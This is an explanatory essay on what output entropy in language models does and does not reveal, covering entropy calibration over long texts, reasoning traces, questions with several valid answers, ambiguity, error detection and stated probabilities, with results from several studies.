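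Text also differs from events because people mostly write about an event after it has happened. The winning numbers in last year's lottery were random before the draw, but a model that has memorized them should give them with almost no entropy. Entropy can also be high when nothing is random. The thousandth digit of π has only one possible value, but a model that can't recall or calculate it should spread its probability evenly over all ten digits, which gives 3.32 bits, the same as for a truly random digit. These entropies are correct for prediction, but they would mislead a reader who used them to judge how random the draw or the digit was.

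Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) acknowledge a related problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study of models' self-knowledge. They note that pretraining is a form of imitating people and that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say.

Post-training then teaches the model to give good answers instead of matching text. On the marble questions, it lowered the entropy by another 0.50 bits on average. The resulting entropy doesn't necessarily match that of real coin flips or of human writing about them.

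### Why a small prediction error can hide a large entropy error

A model can have a very low loss on human text and still have the wrong entropy for some of it, partly because the loss is an average over everything people write. Suppose that one token in a million is the result of a fair coin flip and that a model always gives heads a probability of 99.9%. Its loss on those tokens is 4 bits higher than necessary, but its overall loss rises by only four millionths of a bit per token, which is too little for anyone to notice.

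The entropy can also go wrong as a text gets longer. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared the entropy of a model's own text with its loss on human text. The two should be about equal if the model writes as people do. They proved a limit on the difference, which Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, restate as

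|H(p, q) − H(q)| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (T log M + log(1/ε)).

Here T is the length of the text in tokens, M is the size of the vocabulary, and ε is the model's average prediction error per token, measured as KL divergence with natural logarithms. The theorem applies to the model after a tiny amount of uniform noise is mixed in, so that no text has zero probability.

For a text of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.001, the square root is about 1.41. The limit is larger than T log M, the highest entropy that any text of that length can have, so the theorem rules out nothing. Braverman and colleagues show that no better limit holds in the worst case.

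A model can predict human text almost perfectly and still write text with much higher entropy. Suppose human text has an entropy of 3 bits per token, and a model predicts it perfectly except for a 0.1% chance at each token of slipping into gibberish. Once it slips, it draws every later token uniformly from 100,000 options. Human text never turns into gibberish, so the model's loss on it is 3.0014 bits per token. But when the model writes its own texts of 1,000 tokens, 63% of them will have slipped by the end. On average, 37% of the tokens will be gibberish with 16.6 bits of entropy each, so the overall entropy will be about 8 bits per token.

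Real models behaved somewhat like this. Braverman and colleagues expressed entropy as the number of equally likely next words that would produce it. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, this number was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on text the model had generated.

Newer base models still have the problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four model families with up to 72 billion parameters. The entropy of the models' own text rose as the text got longer. On Wikipedia articles and stories, larger models were hardly better than small ones.

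Their explanation is that a model goes off course when it writes a rare token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the rth most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of producing such a token is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1),

where m is the amount of training data. For stories, α is about 1.1, so ten times as much data lowers the chance by only about a fifth. For computer code, α is about 1.5, and the same increase more than halves it. This fits the results, because larger models did improve noticeably on code.

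Instruction tuning instead reduced the entropy and raised the loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. The size of the effect differed between model families. Whether the entropy is too high or too low therefore depends on the model's training and on the length of the text.

None of this explains GPT-4.1's coin flips, because errors can't accumulate in a one-word answer. The theorem matters for essays, stories and long reasoning traces. For a single choice between two options, a small prediction error does keep the model's entropy close to the true value. For example, a model that gives a fair coin a 60/40 split has a loss only 0.03 bits above the minimum and an entropy only 0.03 bits too low.

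Correcting the entropy of long texts is possible in principle. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of each complete text to a power and rescale, but this requires summing over all possible texts. Ahmed and Singh approximate this correction by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how much entropy is likely to follow. Even a perfect correction would only match the model's entropy to that of human writing, and coin flips described in that writing might still come up heads too often.

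### Randomness inside a reasoning trace

When a model settles its answer while reasoning, the entropy of the final token misses the random choice. The entropy of the answer splits into two parts:

H(answer) = H(answer | trace) + I(answer; trace).

H(answer | trace) is the entropy that remains in the answer after the reasoning is written, and I(answer; trace) is the information the reasoning gives about the answer. If a model's reasoning settles on heads in half of its runs and tails in the other half, the remaining entropy is 0 and the information is 1 bit. For this reason, Gu and colleagues counted sampled answers in their main tests and read token probabilities only with reasoning turned off.

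Measuring an earlier token doesn't solve the problem, because the choice may not happen at any one token. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers could work out a reasoning model's final answer from its internal activations well before the model wrote it.

Adding up the entropy of the whole trace greatly overestimates the randomness of the answer. A model that always answers heads when asked to flip a coin can still word its reasoning in many ways. At half a bit per token, a 500-token trace has 250 bits of entropy, even though the answer never varies. Counting the answers from many complete calls avoids this problem.

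The two kinds of measurement can differ sharply even for short replies. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters answered D to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which have an entropy of 1.92 bits. The correct answer was B. The two measurements can't be of the same token under the same conditions, because a token with zero entropy would be D every time. Either something earlier in the reply had already determined the letter, or the settings differed between the two measurements.

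*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* finds that the way a model's uncertainty rises and falls along a reasoning trace strongly predicts whether its final answer to a mathematics or logic problem is correct. Such problems have one right answer, so uncertainty about the answer usually reflects a lack of knowledge or skill rather than randomness in the world.

### When several answers are right

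High entropy can also be misleading. Kadavath and colleagues hypothesized that a model gives varied answers when it doesn't know the right one. They drew 200 answers per question and estimated the entropy from the answers' probabilities. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, entropy was lower on average when the model was right. But on programming problems, entropy became a worse predictor of success as the models grew, because larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked. The researchers concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer.

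Their measure also counted differences in wording, so a model with eight equally likely ways of giving the same answer would have 3 bits of entropy. A later measure, semantic entropy, avoids this by sampling several replies, grouping those that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy over the groups. Another model usually does the grouping, putting two replies together if each implies the other. Several correct answers with different meanings still count as uncertainty.

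In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing three versions of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer. Another has several and accepts any of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is too vague to answer without clarification. They ran 16 uncertainty measures on five models and checked how well each picked out the wrong answers.

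The problem with several valid answers follows directly from the probabilities. If N answers are equally good and the model treats them equally, each has a probability of 1/N and an uncertainty score of

−log(1/N) = log N.

A model that knows 32 desert animals and names one uniformly at random has an output entropy of 5 bits, the same as if it had guessed blindly among 32 options. Measures based on agreement between samples have the same weakness, because the model's answers differ even when they are all correct.

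The table shows four of the measures, averaged over the five models. A score of 1 means discarding the most uncertain answers removes the wrong ones as efficiently as possible, and 0 means doing so is no better than discarding answers at random.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reply | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
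| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did best on questions with one right answer. On questions with several, they did worse but still clearly better than chance. The models in this test did not reason at length before answering, so the figures may not apply to models that do.

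### Entropy barely detects ambiguity

The models made the opposite error on vague questions. They almost never asked for clarification and instead chose one interpretation and answered it, often with less measured uncertainty than when they got a clear question wrong. Low entropy is therefore poor evidence that a question has only one meaning.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well entropy identifies ambiguous questions. One example is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are accepted answers. They measured this by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question has higher entropy than a randomly chosen unambiguous one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 on ambiguous trivia questions,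 0.56 on TriviaQA and 0.50 on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence.

This is close to a direct test of whether entropy can be used to infer that a question has more than one right answer, and entropy barely passed. The other models showed the same pattern, including two trained with Spectrum Tuning to give more varied answers. Classifiers that read Llama's internal activations scored 0.71 to 0.73 on the ambiguous trivia questions, so the activations contained some information about ambiguity that Llama's answers didn't show. But the classifiers scored only 0.49 to 0.60 on the other two datasets.

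Part of the difficulty is that entropy combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If someone has several hypotheses about a coin, the entropy of the overall prediction is

total = average entropy under each hypothesis + information that the flip would give about the hypotheses.

The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. If a coin is biased 90/10 and is equally likely to favor heads or tails, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 is epistemic. A coin known to be fair also has 1 bit of uncertainty, but all of it is aleatoric. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a proof by Tim Tomov and colleagues that measures based on agreement between samples are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

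A question can be ambiguous even if the model always gives the same answer. "What language do most people in Birmingham speak?" could be about England or Alabama, but the answer is English either way, so the entropy of the answers is zero. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers add nothing when each interpretation leads to exactly one answer and no two interpretations share an answer, because the spread of answers then matches the spread of interpretations. When either condition fails, the answers can be misleading. For ambiguous questions, it makes more sense to have the model list the possible meanings than to measure how much its answers vary.

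### Using entropy to find mistakes

Entropy is most useful for finding errors when a question has only one right answer. The model's accuracy then can't exceed the share of its replies that give its most common answer. If it splits its replies evenly among four answers, at least three quarters of the replies are wrong. High entropy over meanings is therefore strong evidence that a model is unreliable on such questions, however it was trained.

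Low entropy doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and entropy separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.77 to 0.92. Misconceptions are hard to detect with entropy because a model that has learned one will repeat it consistently. On ordinary trivia, where mistakes are more often guesses, low entropy is better evidence that an answer is right.

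When a question has several right answers, high entropy may only mean that the model knows many of them, so checking whether each reply is valid is more useful than measuring how much the replies disagree. When the request is for a fair coin flip, low entropy is a mistake. A system that treated low entropy as a sign of quality would give GPT-4.1's constant "heads" almost the best possible score and reject a perfect sampler. Toney-Wails and Wails recommend measuring validity and closeness to the target distribution separately, or combining both in one score.

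It therefore helps to know what kind of question the model is answering before using entropy to judge the answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and also tried a score that took ambiguity into account. Some uncertainty measures improved by more than 10 points on a 100-point version of the scale in the table above. Ambiguity labels helped even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions were ambiguous.

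### Are stated probabilities a better guide?

A large model's stated distribution describes the randomness of a coin or a die better than its output entropy does. GPT-4.1 could explain that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but its output entropy was nearly zero. Stated percentages were also closer to real survey results than simulated answers were, although a small model wrote very poor distributions when it had to calculate them.

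A stated distribution over answers is different from stated confidence in one answer. In the test by Goloburda and colleagues, the score for stated confidence fell more than any other measure's when questions had several right answers, from 0.611 to 0.262. GPT-4.1's stated confidence stayed competitive with the other measures, while Llama 3.3 70B's became nearly useless. A model asked how likely it is that "camel" is the right answer may answer as if only one animal counts.

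Stated probabilities are hard to check against real events, because each event happens only once. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by simulating paper submissions, company loans and possible leaks of secret information by an AI agent. In each simulation, a set of factors completely determines the outcome, but the written description leaves some of them out. The researchers can then calculate the exact probability of the outcome given only the description. For instance, one simulated paper has an 86% chance of acceptance.

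Sixteen recent models received 25 example cases with known outcomes and estimated the probabilities of new ones. The score is the KL divergence from the true probability, so lower is better. For the paper with an 86% chance, an estimate of 70% scores 0.07 and an estimate of 99% scores 0.25. The overconfident estimate is penalized much more here, even though it is slightly closer to the truth. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best average on paper submissions, and Sonnet 5.5 had the best on the other two. Eight of the 16 were specialized decision models, which mostly offered the best accuracy for their price.

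The benchmark also shows why good calibration isn't enough. A model that predicted the overall acceptance rate for every paper would be perfectly calibrated, because that share of papers would be accepted. But its estimates would contain no information about any particular paper, and the KL divergence would show this.

Dai and colleagues did not measure the entropy of the models' sampled answers on the same cases, so their results can't show whether the models' stated estimates or their sampled answers are more accurate in general. Researchers could easily use the benchmark to compare the two by asking each model to estimate the chance of acceptance and to simulate the decision many times, then scoring both against the true probability.
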